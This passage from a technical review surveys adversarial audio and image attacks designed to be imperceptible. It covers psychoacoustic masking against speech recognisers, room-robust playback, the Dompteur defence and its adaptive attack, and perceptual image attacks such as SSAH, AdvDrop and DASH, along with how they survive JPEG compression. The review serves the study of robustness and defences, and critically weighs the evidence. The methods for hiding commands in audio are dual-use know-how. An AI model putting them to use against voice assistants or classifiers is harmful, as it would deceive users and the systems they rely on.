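Schönherr and colleagues tested the method on 70 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured audible noise as the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold, counting times and frequencies with no excess as zero. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Without thresholds, the attack had a word error rate of 1.43 per cent and an average excess of 11.62 dB. Adding thresholds with a tolerance of 20 dB reduced the excess to 7.04 dB but raised the word error rate to 64.29 per cent.

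Schönherr and colleagues recovered part of the loss by improving the timing. The original attack had divided the recording equally among the speech sounds of the target sentence. They replaced this with forced alignment, an algorithm that finds which stretch of the recording best suits each sound. The recording then needed less alteration to match the target, so the word error rate fell to 36.43 per cent and the excess to 5.49 dB. The table shows how the tolerance affects speech, with forced alignment and 500 steps of gradient descent.

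| Tolerance | Word error rate | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

None of these settings kept the whole perturbation under the threshold. The paper's headline success rate of up to 98 per cent comes from a separate trial that allowed up to 5,000 steps, and was reached with a tolerance of 40 dB. With no tolerance, at least 91 of 100 attacks in that trial eventually succeeded, but extra steps also tend to add noise.

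### Hearing the noise but not the command

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In one, 22 people typed out what they heard in original and altered recordings. Their word error rates were almost the same, at 12.59 per cent for the originals and 12.61 per cent for the altered recordings. None of them was a native English speaker, which helps explain the errors on the originals. Nobody made out the hidden sentence or recognised any speech in the perturbation alone.

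People can transcribe speech accurately over an audible hiss, so the researchers also ran a MUSHRA test of sound quality. They recruited 30 people, excluded three who failed the test's checks, and used three recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners rated the versions made with thresholds significantly higher than those made without, but they normally rated the original higher still. For one birdsong recording, many gave the altered versions more than 80 points out of 100, close to the original. The thresholds made the perturbations less objectionable, but listeners comparing the altered recordings with the original usually heard a difference.

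The tolerance affected listeners' ratings less than the table might suggest. They rated the zero-tolerance versions significantly higher than the 40 dB versions, but their ratings for 0 and 20 dB did not differ significantly. Attacks with a low tolerance need more steps to succeed, and each step can add noise. The test also included only successful attacks, so it left out recordings where a strict threshold kept the attack from reaching its target within 500 steps.

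### Penalising the excess

Qin and colleagues used the threshold as a penalty that actively reduces excess noise. Their target was Lingvo, a recogniser in which a single neural network turns sound into text. For each window of the recording, they minimised

$$\ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\big(\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\big)$$

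Here, ℓ_net is low when the network f outputs the target sentence y. p̄_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ_x(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording at that frequency, both in decibels. Researchers call this kind of penalty a hinge because it is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line. With windows of 2,048 samples, the penalty averages over 1,025 frequencies.

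In the earlier example of a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, a 40 dB error at 850 Hz was 5.4 dB above the threshold. If such a perturbation occupied only one of the 1,025 frequencies, it would add only 0.005 to the average. Zhen and colleagues' codec loss uses the worst frequency instead of the average, so it would respond strongly to this error. Averaging makes the optimisation smoother, but it may barely penalise a narrow, audible component unless α is large.

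The researchers found this penalty hard to minimise from the start, because it is difficult to bring a large perturbation under the threshold while still fooling the network, so they split the search into two stages. In the first, they ignored masking and looked for a perturbation with a small L∞ norm, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. In the second, they removed the limit on the norm and added the penalty. The program raised α while the attack succeeded and lowered it when the attack failed. The perturbation could then grow in the loud parts of the recording and shrink elsewhere.

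The attack made Lingvo transcribe the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings, whereas Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. The targets were about as long as the original sentences, and Qin and colleagues described much longer targets as unrealistic.

The study recruited 80 online workers for three listening experiments and removed three who failed simple checks. Each worker took part in one experiment and made 20 judgements. They wore headphones and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

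| Question | Clean recording | Masked attack | Norm-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this identical to the clean recording? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which of the two is more natural? (chose the clean one) | – | 66% | 82% |

When people heard a masked recording on its own, they reported noise about as often as for a clean one. The difference between 19 and 23 per cent wasn't statistically significant, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. When they heard it alongside the original, they preferred the original 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If listeners chose the original whenever they heard a difference and guessed otherwise, they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs. The same calculation gives nearly two-thirds for the norm-limited attack.

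The masked attack fell below the usual 75 per cent detection threshold, but it did not meet the stricter standard of being indistinguishable from the original. It would be well hidden from a listener who has never heard the original, which is the more likely situation in practice.

Online tests may also make perturbations seem less audible than they are. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that researchers can't control online workers' hearing or equipment well enough to establish that a change is imperceptible, and recommends using a soundproof room and controlled headphones. It uses online workers only to check whether altered recordings sound plausible, which is a weaker property than imperceptibility.

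### Rooms

All of these attacks deliver a sound file directly to the recogniser. If someone plays the recording through a loudspeaker, the microphone also picks up reflections from the walls and furniture. These reflections strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and shift them in time. An attack tuned to one exact waveform may well fail, and Qin and colleagues' masked examples never reached their targets in simulated rooms.

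To make attacks work in different rooms, Qin and colleagues minimised the average attack loss over many randomly generated rooms. They tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms. With a norm limit alone, the attacks reached the exact target 63 per cent of the time. When they added the masking penalty, about a fifth of the examples stopped working even in a small set of training rooms. The others reached their targets in about 50 per cent of the tests.

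These perturbations were much easier to hear. Workers reported noise in 83 per cent of the robust, masked recordings, compared with 6 per cent of the clean ones and 100 per cent of the robust recordings without masking. When they compared a robust, masked recording with the original, they picked out the original 89 per cent of the time. Masking still helped, since they found the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one in 91 per cent of comparisons.

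Robustness and inaudibility conflict partly because a perturbation that works in many rooms has to satisfy more conditions. A tiny perturbation might be fitted to the precise timing of one waveform, but one that works on average across hundreds of distorted versions usually has to be larger. Background noise also drowns out the faintest components. The attacker can make them louder, but only up to the masking threshold if they are to stay inaudible.

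A room can also make a masked perturbation audible. Qin and colleagues argue that a room multiplies the recording and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, so a perturbation under the original threshold should stay roughly under the new one. This holds if the room affects nearby frequencies about equally, but it can fail otherwise, because the masker is often at a different frequency from the perturbation. Suppose a room weakens the 70 dB tone at 1 kHz to 60 dB and leaves 1,170 Hz unchanged. The masking threshold at 1,170 Hz falls from 45.7 to 32 dB, so a 40 dB perturbation there that was inaudible is now 8 dB above the threshold.

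Other researchers accepted audible noise and asked only whether people understood the command. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six examples designed for playback through a loudspeaker. For five of the examples, only one or two people picked the target phrase from a list of eight, even after learning that the recording contained a voice. The paper concludes that the examples "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but noise can be very noticeable. Qin and colleagues point out that one of the perturbations was stronger than the original audio.

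*Imperio* (Schönherr et al., 2019) attacks Kaldi with audio played through the air in real rooms, including rooms whose characteristics were unknown when the examples were created. The attack can run with or without hearing thresholds, which only make the perturbations less perceptible.

### A single optimisation

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi combined the two stages into one in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023). From the first step, their algorithm penalises any excess over the masking threshold. Their masking model distinguishes tones from noise, as the full MPEG model does. They attacked a newer recogniser, trained with the SpeechBrain toolkit, using 50 recordings and four target sentences.

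They asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge the results. In the table, a higher signal-to-noise ratio means a weaker perturbation.

| Version | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 90% | – |
| L2 norm | 14% | 0% | 22.7 dB |
| Masking penalty | 36% | 44% | 7.1 dB |
| L2 norm, robust to rooms | 2% | not tested | 15.6 dB |
| Masking penalty, robust to rooms | 6% | 0% | 3.6 dB |

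The masking penalty made the perturbation about 37 times as powerful but harder to hear. The signal-to-noise ratio got worse, although the abstract lists it among the improvements. A worse ratio is acceptable here because the method moves energy to places where the recording can mask it.

The masked recordings did worse with listeners than those of Qin and colleagues. People judged 36 per cent of them clean, compared with 82 per cent of the originals. Asked to choose between an altered recording and the original, they identified the original 80 per cent of the time, whether the attack used the L2 norm or the masking penalty. It isn't clear how much of the gap between the studies is due to the single-stage method, because the recognisers and listeners also differed, and the online survey displayed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given people a clue.

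The attacks also performed much worse in a real room than in simulated ones. In simulation, the robust attack with masking had an average word error rate of 26 per cent. When Ettenhofer and colleagues played their examples in an office, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, every version had a rate of about 95 per cent or more, and none produced its target exactly. When they adjusted the simulated reverberation to match the office, the success rate of a robust attack rose to only 8.4 per cent. They suspected that the simulation had left out other effects, such as distortion from the microphone and loudspeaker.

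### Scores in place of listeners

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used a softer penalty and did not recruit listeners. With t_n(f) as the masking threshold in decibels for frame n and frequency f, they minimised the attack loss together with

$$L_{\text{percep}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n}\sum_{f} w_n(f)\,|\delta_n(f)|^2, \qquad w_n(f) = 10^{-\beta\, t_n(f)}$$

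where N is the number of frames. They set β to 0.06, so raising the threshold by 20 dB reduces the weight to about a sixteenth. A β of 0.1 would divide the power of each component by the power of its threshold. Unlike the hinge, this penalty also counts components that lie below the threshold, so it discourages perturbations that nobody would hear. In return, it is a simple weighted sum of squares, and the program can compute the weights once and then work directly on the waveform. Szurley and Kolter report that this avoided the instability of methods that differentiate through the frequency analysis.

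They attacked a version of the DeepSpeech recogniser, using 100 recordings and the target phrase "open the door". All the attacks succeeded, with or without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB but raised PESQ, the speech-quality score, from 3.3 to 4.0. When they increased the penalty's weight further, PESQ approached its maximum of 4.5, which they took to mean that a listener would hear no difference.

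PESQ predicts quality ratings, so that conclusion needs a listening test. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses both PESQ and the signal-to-noise ratio to judge altered voices, but notes that it is unknown how closely these measures match human hearing.

More recent work has started to collect the missing data, at least for music. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips, made from 1,000 tracks with six kinds of adversarial perturbation. People rated how similar each pair sounded and chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original. The researchers used these judgements to evaluate existing metrics and argue for a new one trained to match human hearing. As with LPIPS, choices between two altered versions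 can't show where a change becomes noticeable.

### Would an ideal codec remove the perturbation?

An ideal codec would discard everything that people can't hear. If a listener couldn't tell an altered recording from the original, the codec would turn both into the same sound. A recogniser that received only the codec's output would then have to transcribe both the same way. On this argument, inaudible attacks work only because recognisers receive information that people don't.

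The reasoning is valid, but no useful codec could meet this standard. A series of 1,000 recordings could begin with one sentence and end with a clearly different one, even though each recording is indistinguishable from the next. An ideal codec would have to give the same output for recordings 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on to the end, so it would turn two different sentences into the same sound. A codec that preserves the difference between those sentences must, somewhere in the series, give different outputs for two recordings that nobody can tell apart.

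A codec's rounding can enlarge a small change in the input. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 14.9 becomes 10 and one of 15.1 becomes 20, so a change of 0.2 in the input produces a change of 10 in the output. If the steps are fine enough, people won't hear either change, but the recogniser still receives the larger one. An attacker can look for small changes that push many coefficients across rounding boundaries. The codec reduces the number of inaudible changes an attacker can use, but the recogniser's output still has to be stable under those that remain.

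Actual codecs also remove less than an ideal codec, which would discard every inaudible component of a recording. An MP3 encoder is designed to keep its own errors inaudible, and it can do that without removing everything inaudible in the recording. At high bit rates, it may preserve much of a perturbation. An ideal codec would also erase the inaudible perturbations that some people add to their own recordings to prevent voice cloning.

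Schönherr and colleagues encoded some of their adversarial examples as MP3s, but gave no figures for the results. Kaldi no longer output the target sentence correctly, but it didn't recover the original sentence either. The errors may have been partly because Kaldi hadn't been trained on MP3 audio. They expected training on such audio to move the vulnerability into the audible range without removing it.

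### Recognisers that discard inaudible sound

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, tested this idea by building a recogniser that ignores sound below the masking threshold. Before Kaldi processes a recording, Dompteur multiplies each component S by

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where n is the frame, k the frequency and H the masking threshold. With the margin Φ at 0 dB, the filter removes only what the model of hearing predicts to be inaudible. With a margin of 12 dB, it also removes some sounds that people can hear. In addition, Dompteur discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers retrained Kaldi on the filtered sound.

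Dompteur was only slightly less accurate than standard Kaldi on unaltered speech. With no margin, its word error rate was 6.10 per cent, compared with 5.90 per cent for standard Kaldi. When standard Kaldi was given filtered recordings, its rate rose to 8.74 per cent. Eisenhofer and colleagues took this as evidence that standard Kaldi had been relying on sounds people can't hear. Some of the increase may instead be due to the unfamiliar gaps that the filter leaves in the spectrum.

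Schönherr and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack failed every time against Dompteur, which removes exactly the ranges where the attack places its changes. The more important test used an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and includes the filter in the gradient calculation. The table shows the results for 50 recordings with one target sentence. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio is an average over 16-millisecond segments, and a negative value means the perturbation is stronger than the speech.

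| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Standard Kaldi, with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
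| Dompteur, margin of 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

With no margin, Dompteur is the closest of these systems to the ideal codec, but the adaptive attack still succeeded every time. It needed a perturbation 5.35 dB stronger than the one used against standard Kaldi. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 24.33 dB, but this matches the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB and so appears to describe the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. The strongest protection came from removing audible sound too, which made recognition of unaltered speech less accurate, with a word error rate of 7.83 per cent at a margin of 14 dB.

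Music weakened the defence further. With no margin, all 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, with an average ratio of 26.35 dB. The unmasked attack on standard Kaldi needed more noise, with a ratio of 23.26 dB. Restricting the frequency range without the masking filter wasn't enough either, because the attack put its perturbation into the remaining frequencies at about the same strength.

The attack may have failed completely at 14 dB partly because of its search method. The filter gives every discarded component a gradient of zero, so the gradient gives no indication that raising one above the cut-off would help. A search that replaced the abrupt cut-off with a smooth curve might find examples that this one missed. Eisenhofer and colleagues also caution that attacks might still succeed on other recordings.

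In a listening test with 355 online participants, people found the attacks on Dompteur significantly easier to notice than those on standard Kaldi. This supports the more modest form of the ideal-codec argument, that discarding inaudible sound can force an attacker to make audible changes. Those changes may not protect users, because a listener may attribute the noise to a poor connection, or a voice assistant may pick up the audio when nobody is in the room.

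Many newer speech models first compress sound into codes with a neural codec. This resembles Dompteur's design, but developers usually train such codecs without a masking threshold, so the codes may well retain inaudible details and lose audible ones. An attacker who has the codec's weights can also compute gradients through it. The listening tests on Kaldi, Lingvo, DeepSpeech and SpeechBrain don't show how large a perturbation these newer models would require, or whether people would hear it.

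## Adversarial images built with models of colour, texture and frequency

Attacks on image classifiers have also borrowed from research on vision, but they usually use one property at a time instead of a full visibility model such as Watson's. Some put their changes in textured areas, some measure colour difference, and others alter mainly fine detail. The evidence that the changes are hard to see is also weaker than for audio, because researchers have mostly judged the altered images by eye or with a metric, often the same one the attack had minimised.

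### Weighting pixels by local texture

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, made changes cheaper in the textured parts of an image. For each pixel i, their program computes SD, the standard deviation of the values in the 3-by-3 patch around it, and divides the size of the change by it:

$$D(x, x+\delta) = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\mathrm{SD}_i}$$

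Suppose SD is 0.1 at a pixel among rocks and 0.005 at a pixel in the sky. Changing the rock pixel by 0.01 then adds 0.1 to the distance, while changing the sky pixel by the same amount adds 2.

This formula probably overestimates how much change strong textures can hide. Doubling the contrast of a texture doubles the change it allows, which corresponds to an exponent w of 1 in Watson's masking formula, well above the values he used and later measured. On a flat patch, SD is zero and the penalty is infinite, so a program needs to add a small constant that the published formula lacks. The formula also treats the outline of a roof as texture, although nothing masks a change to a pixel on the sky side of that outline.

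The attack maximises the gap between the probability of the target label and the highest probability of any other label, and it keeps D below a fixed budget. The highest probability has a sharp corner wherever another label takes the lead, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$\max_{i\ne t} P_i \approx \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i\neq t} e^{kP_i}$$

For probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.84 with k = 1 and 0.2000005 with k = 100, so k has to be large.

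Finding the best combination of pixels would take far too long, so the program picks them greedily. It scores each pixel by multiplying the slope of the gap there by SD, which gives the improvement per unit of distance. If a sky pixel has a slope of 5 and a rock pixel a slope of 1, their scores are 0.025 and 0.1, so the rock pixel ranks higher. In each round, the program changes the 20 pixels with the highest scores by 0.01, then recomputes the slopes. It stops when the total distance reaches the limit.

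Luo and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Under the heading of human perception, they printed a few sample images and judged them by eye. They also reported an average distance of 51.98 on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.25 for JSMA, an older attack that pushes a small number of pixels to their maximum value. Their attack chose pixels to keep this distance small, so the lower score is weak evidence of what viewers would notice.

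### Colour distance in place of the pixel norm

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, replaced the pixel norm with CIEDE2000, the colour-difference formula. They compute the difference ΔE at each pixel p and combine the results as an L2 norm would:

$$C(x,x') = \sqrt{\sum_p \Delta E_{00}(x_p, x'_p)^2}$$

A limit on colour difference can allow larger pixel changes than a limit on a norm. For a grey pixel with all three channels at 128, adding 10 to every channel produces an L2 change of 17.3 levels and a colour difference of about 3.7 units. Adding 10 to green alone produces a smaller L2 change of 10 levels but a larger colour difference of about 8.2 units, because the grey takes on a tint.

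Those figures apply to large patches. The order could be reversed for pixel-sized noise, because people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour, and the first change shifts the lightness by 3.9 units while the second shifts it by 2.8. An attack that minimises C may therefore favour the kind of noise people see best.

The penalty version is Carlini and Wagner's attack with C in place of the L2 norm, so it has to search for a suitable weight c on the attack loss for each image.

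The alternating version, PerC-AL, avoids that search. At each step, if the network still classifies the image correctly, the program moves the image along the gradient of the attack loss. Otherwise, it moves the image to reduce C. The steps get smaller over time, and the image ends up close to the point where the label changes.

In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran PerC-AL and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same network, using images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PerC-AL's changes had a larger average L2 norm than Carlini and Wagner's (4.35 compared with 1.51) but a smaller average colour distance (90.6 compared with 152.5). PerC-AL minimises colour distance, so the smaller distance shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't establish that people would notice the changes less.

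Both perturbations may already have been too faint to see. If the photographs were 224 pixels square, the usual size for this network, the typical colour difference per pixel was about 0.7 units for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.4 for PerC-AL. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* gives a rough scale on which people can't see differences below 1, can see those between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice larger ones at a glance. But a few pixels can be conspicuous even when the average difference is small. PerC-AL's largest change to a single value averaged 0.12, or 31 of 255 levels, three times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

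CIEDE2000 also takes a lot of computation to optimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that it involves complicated, non-convex operations and doesn't correspond to an ordinary distance in any colour space. The paper's attack uses the older CIELAB distance, which is a plain L2 norm once the colours are converted to CIELAB. This distance overstates differences between vivid colours, so an attack that relies on it will limit changes to those colours more than necessary.

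### Removing detail and hiding in it

AdvDrop, which Duan, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes information from an image instead of adding noise. It rounds the DCT coefficients of each block, much as a JPEG encoder does, but chooses the step sizes to make the network misclassify the image. Because rounding has no usable gradient, AdvDrop replaces it with a smooth approximation while searching for those step sizes.

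This design has a built-in form of masking, because rounding never changes a coefficient by more than the coefficient's own size. It either sets a coefficient c to zero, an error of |c|, or moves it by at most half a step, which only happens when |c| is at least half a step. In a clear sky, the fine-detail coefficients are almost all close to zero, so AdvDrop can't add grain there. Large steps can still turn a gentle gradient into visible blocks.

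The 2022 study by Luo, Lin and colleagues introduced another approach, SSAH, which penalises changes to the coarse content of the image. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one low-frequency part and three parts that hold fine detail. With the Haar wavelet that they chose, keeping only the low-frequency part amounts to replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. If φ is that operation, the penalty is

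$$D_{\mathrm{lf}}(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_1$$

Adding 8 levels to all four pixels of a block gives a penalty of 4 × 8, or 32. Adding 8 to two diagonally opposite pixels and subtracting 8 from the other two gives a penalty of zero, because the block's average stays the same. The penalty doesn't account for masking, so an attack could also cover a plain sky with this fine checkerboard, which viewers close enough to the screen could see. In the examples that Cheng Luo and colleagues show, the perturbation gathers around edges and textures, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

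The attack loss compares features that the network computes before it chooses a label. It makes the altered image's features less similar to those of the original and more similar to those of the least similar image in the same batch. When either similarity is already close to its goal, it gets less weight, which avoids unnecessary changes. The attack is called SSA when it runs without the low-frequency penalty.

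The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. The low-frequency distance is the L2 norm of the change in φ. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a network's features between two whole sets of images.

| Attack | Success | L2 norm | Largest change | Low-frequency distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.3% | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
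| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 4.35 | 0.12 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| AdvDrop | 99.8% | 14.95 | 0.06 | 5.67 | 11.28 |
| SSA | 98.6% | 2.34 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.0% | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

SSAH has by far the best low-frequency distance, but its penalty minimises nearly the same quantity. Its lead on FID is better evidence because the attack didn't optimise FID. But most of that lead comes from the attack loss, since SSA already scores 4.63 without the frequency penalty. FID can also rise because a perturbation disturbs the network that computes it, whether or not people can see the change. SSAH did worse than PerC-AL on colour distance, with a score of 124.3. The study included no test with viewers.

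Some of the comparisons are unreliable. The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a fixed weight c, whereas the original method searches for the smallest c that works. They also required a large confidence margin, so the attack keeps changing an image after its label has flipped. For AdvDrop, the paper reports identical ImageNet results for targeted and untargeted attacks, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

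These attacks are less effective against networks that resist small changes. Cheng Luo and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 against a network trained on adversarial examples, which classified 89.98 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 60.6 per cent under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 60.4 under SSAH and 70.3 under AdvDrop, but was still 89.8 under PerC-AL. Against a second, more resistant network, none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than about 6 points. The tests limited every change to 8/255, which removes PerC-AL's main advantage, so they don't show how effective it would be with larger changes.

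### SSIM and a mixture of older attacks

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses SSIM as the distance measure. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) uses SSIM only to choose among existing attacks, which avoids most of the difficulty of optimising it pixel by pixel.

DASH runs ten existing attacks on the same image, nearly all of them designed around pixel norms, and takes a weighted average of the results. An eleventh option leaves the image unchanged. The average becomes the input to the next stage, which does the same with its own weights. With three stages there are only 33 weights to learn, and they are the same for every image. Training minimises

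$$L = 1.3\, f_y(x') + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

where f_y is the network's confidence in the correct label.

Nafi and colleagues tested DASH on seven networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On one CIFAR-100 network, DASH succeeded every time with an average SSIM of 0.944, while AdvAD, a perceptual attack based on the step-by-step process that diffusion image generators use, succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time with an SSIM of 0.832. The researchers measured visibility only with SSIM, LPIPS and FID, and SSIM was part of DASH's loss.

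Carlini and Wagner's attack, which contains no model of vision, had a higher SSIM than DASH on four of the seven networks and a higher SSIM than AdvAD on all seven. Nafi and colleagues had tuned its settings carefully and concluded that older attacks can still be very effective when tuned well. In another experiment, they replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the loss. The average LPIPS distance worsened slightly, from 0.0139 to 0.0155, so putting a metric in the loss doesn't guarantee a better score on it.

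On the same CIFAR-100 network, the attack succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time with one stage, with an SSIM of 0.985. With two stages it succeeded every time, but SSIM fell to 0.946 and LPIPS rose from 0.0027 to 0.0115. The researchers suggest that extra stages help the search escape from poor solutions. Part of the gain may simply come from allowing larger changes to the image. Each stage starts from the output of the last one, so an attack limited to 7/255 per stage can change the image by up to 21/255 over three stages.

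### Surviving JPEG compression

An attack that hides its changes in fine detail puts them where JPEG rounds most coarsely, because the step sizes in JPEG's example quantization matrix come from the same kind of visibility data that the attack relies on. This parallels the argument that an ideal audio codec would remove inaudible perturbations.

A perturbation that changes the pixels of a plain 8-by-8 block by a root mean square of 3 levels has an L2 norm of 3 × 8 = 24, which the DCT preserves. If the whole perturbation is one coarse pattern with a quantisation step of 11, quantisation rounds its coefficient of 24 to 2 steps, which decode to 22. If it is one fine diagonal pattern with a step of 100, the coefficient rounds to 0 and the perturbation disappears. If it is spread evenly over all 64 patterns, each coefficient has a magnitude of 3, and even the smallest step of 10 removes it.

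Whether the fine pattern survives compression depends heavily on the quality setting. Common encoders use the example matrix unchanged at a setting of 50 and shrink its steps to about a fifth at 90. A step of 100 then becomes 20, so the fine pattern comes back as 20 instead of disappearing. Rounding can also enlarge a change in a textured block, as it can in an audio codec.

Nafi and colleagues measured the attacks' success before and after compression. The first two rows of the table are attacks that use only a network's outputs. AutoAttack is a standard set of norm-limited attacks.

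| Attack | Network | Success before JPEG | Success after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 26.7% |
| Square | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Resistant, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 61.6% |
| AutoAttack | Resistant, CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| DASH | Resistant, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Resistant, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 87.7% |
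| DASH, one stage | Resistant, CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | 34.1% |
| DASH, three stages | Resistant, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 99.9% |

The one-stage version of DASH changed images less than the versions with more stages, by all three of the study's measures, but compression cut its success by more than half. Compression barely affected the three-stage version's success, but its images had lower SSIM. One likely reason attacks differ in how well they survive compression is how far each pushes an image past the point where the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, as Nafi and colleagues ran it, stops as soon as the network mislabels the image, so a small disturbance can undo it. DASH keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct label after that point.

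Bo Luo and colleagues had found much the same in 2018. Their attack keeps widening the gap between the target label and the others until it uses up the budget. After JPEG compression, 76 per cent of its successful CIFAR-10 examples still produced the target label, compared with 52.3 per cent for an iterative version of Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient-sign attack. Under heavy random noise, the figures were 62 and 21.5 per cent. JSMA came second in these tests, although its images looked the worst, because it makes a few large changes, which noise disrupts less than many small ones.

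These experiments don't isolate the effect of frequency, because the attacks also differ in strength and in how far they push the label. Testing SSAH would show most directly whether compression removes high-frequency perturbations, but the SSAH paper tried only bit-depth reduction, which rounds the pixel values instead of the frequency components. SSAH survived bit-depth reduction on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports sending 200 altered photographs to three commercial image-recognition services, where SSAH succeeded 18.7 to 38 per cent of the time and AdvDrop 15.8 to 17.8 per cent.

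An attacker could protect the perturbation from compression by moving it to lower frequencies. Cheng Luo and colleagues cite evidence that low-frequency perturbations work especially well against defended networks but are easier to see. An attacker who expects compression can also include it in the optimisation, as the adaptive attack on Dompteur did with the masking filter.

### Attacks that need no model of vision

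Some researchers have recently questioned whether attacks need perceptual priors. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer attacks, which optimise an image against one network and then use it on others. Researchers usually compare these attacks at an L∞ budget of 16/255, where the more successful attacks tend to produce images with worse quality scores.

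Dai and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading. At a budget of 16/255, a basic projected-gradient attack looks cleaner than other attacks but succeeds only 32 per cent of the time. Stronger attacks can reach the same success rate with a much smaller budget, and they then score better. For an attacker, the fair comparison is how much each method changes the image at a given success rate.

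They then changed the update rule. An attack with an L∞ budget tends to push many pixel values right up to the limit ε, which leaves visible speckles. To discourage this, they add a penalty on the largest change:

$$\min_\delta\; -J(x+\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The penalty has a slope only for the largest change, which is the problem that Carlini and Wagner met with this norm. Dai and colleagues rewrite it as

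$$\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_{\lVert z\rVert_1\le\lambda}\; \sum_i \delta_i z_i$$

where the best z puts its whole allowance on the largest change. The program keeps a running estimate of z, called v, and updates it together with the perturbation:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = P\big(\delta + \alpha(u - v)\big), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = P_1\big(v + \beta(2\delta_{\text{new}} - \delta)\big)$$

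u is the direction that the original attack would take, and α and β are step sizes. P restores the pixel limits, and P₁ keeps the summed absolute values of v within λ. Where a change stays near the limit for several steps, v builds up and pushes it back. When the sum exceeds λ, P₁ reduces the size of every entry of v by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero, so v mainly pushes back the largest changes. Methods that update the two quantities together in this way are called primal-dual.

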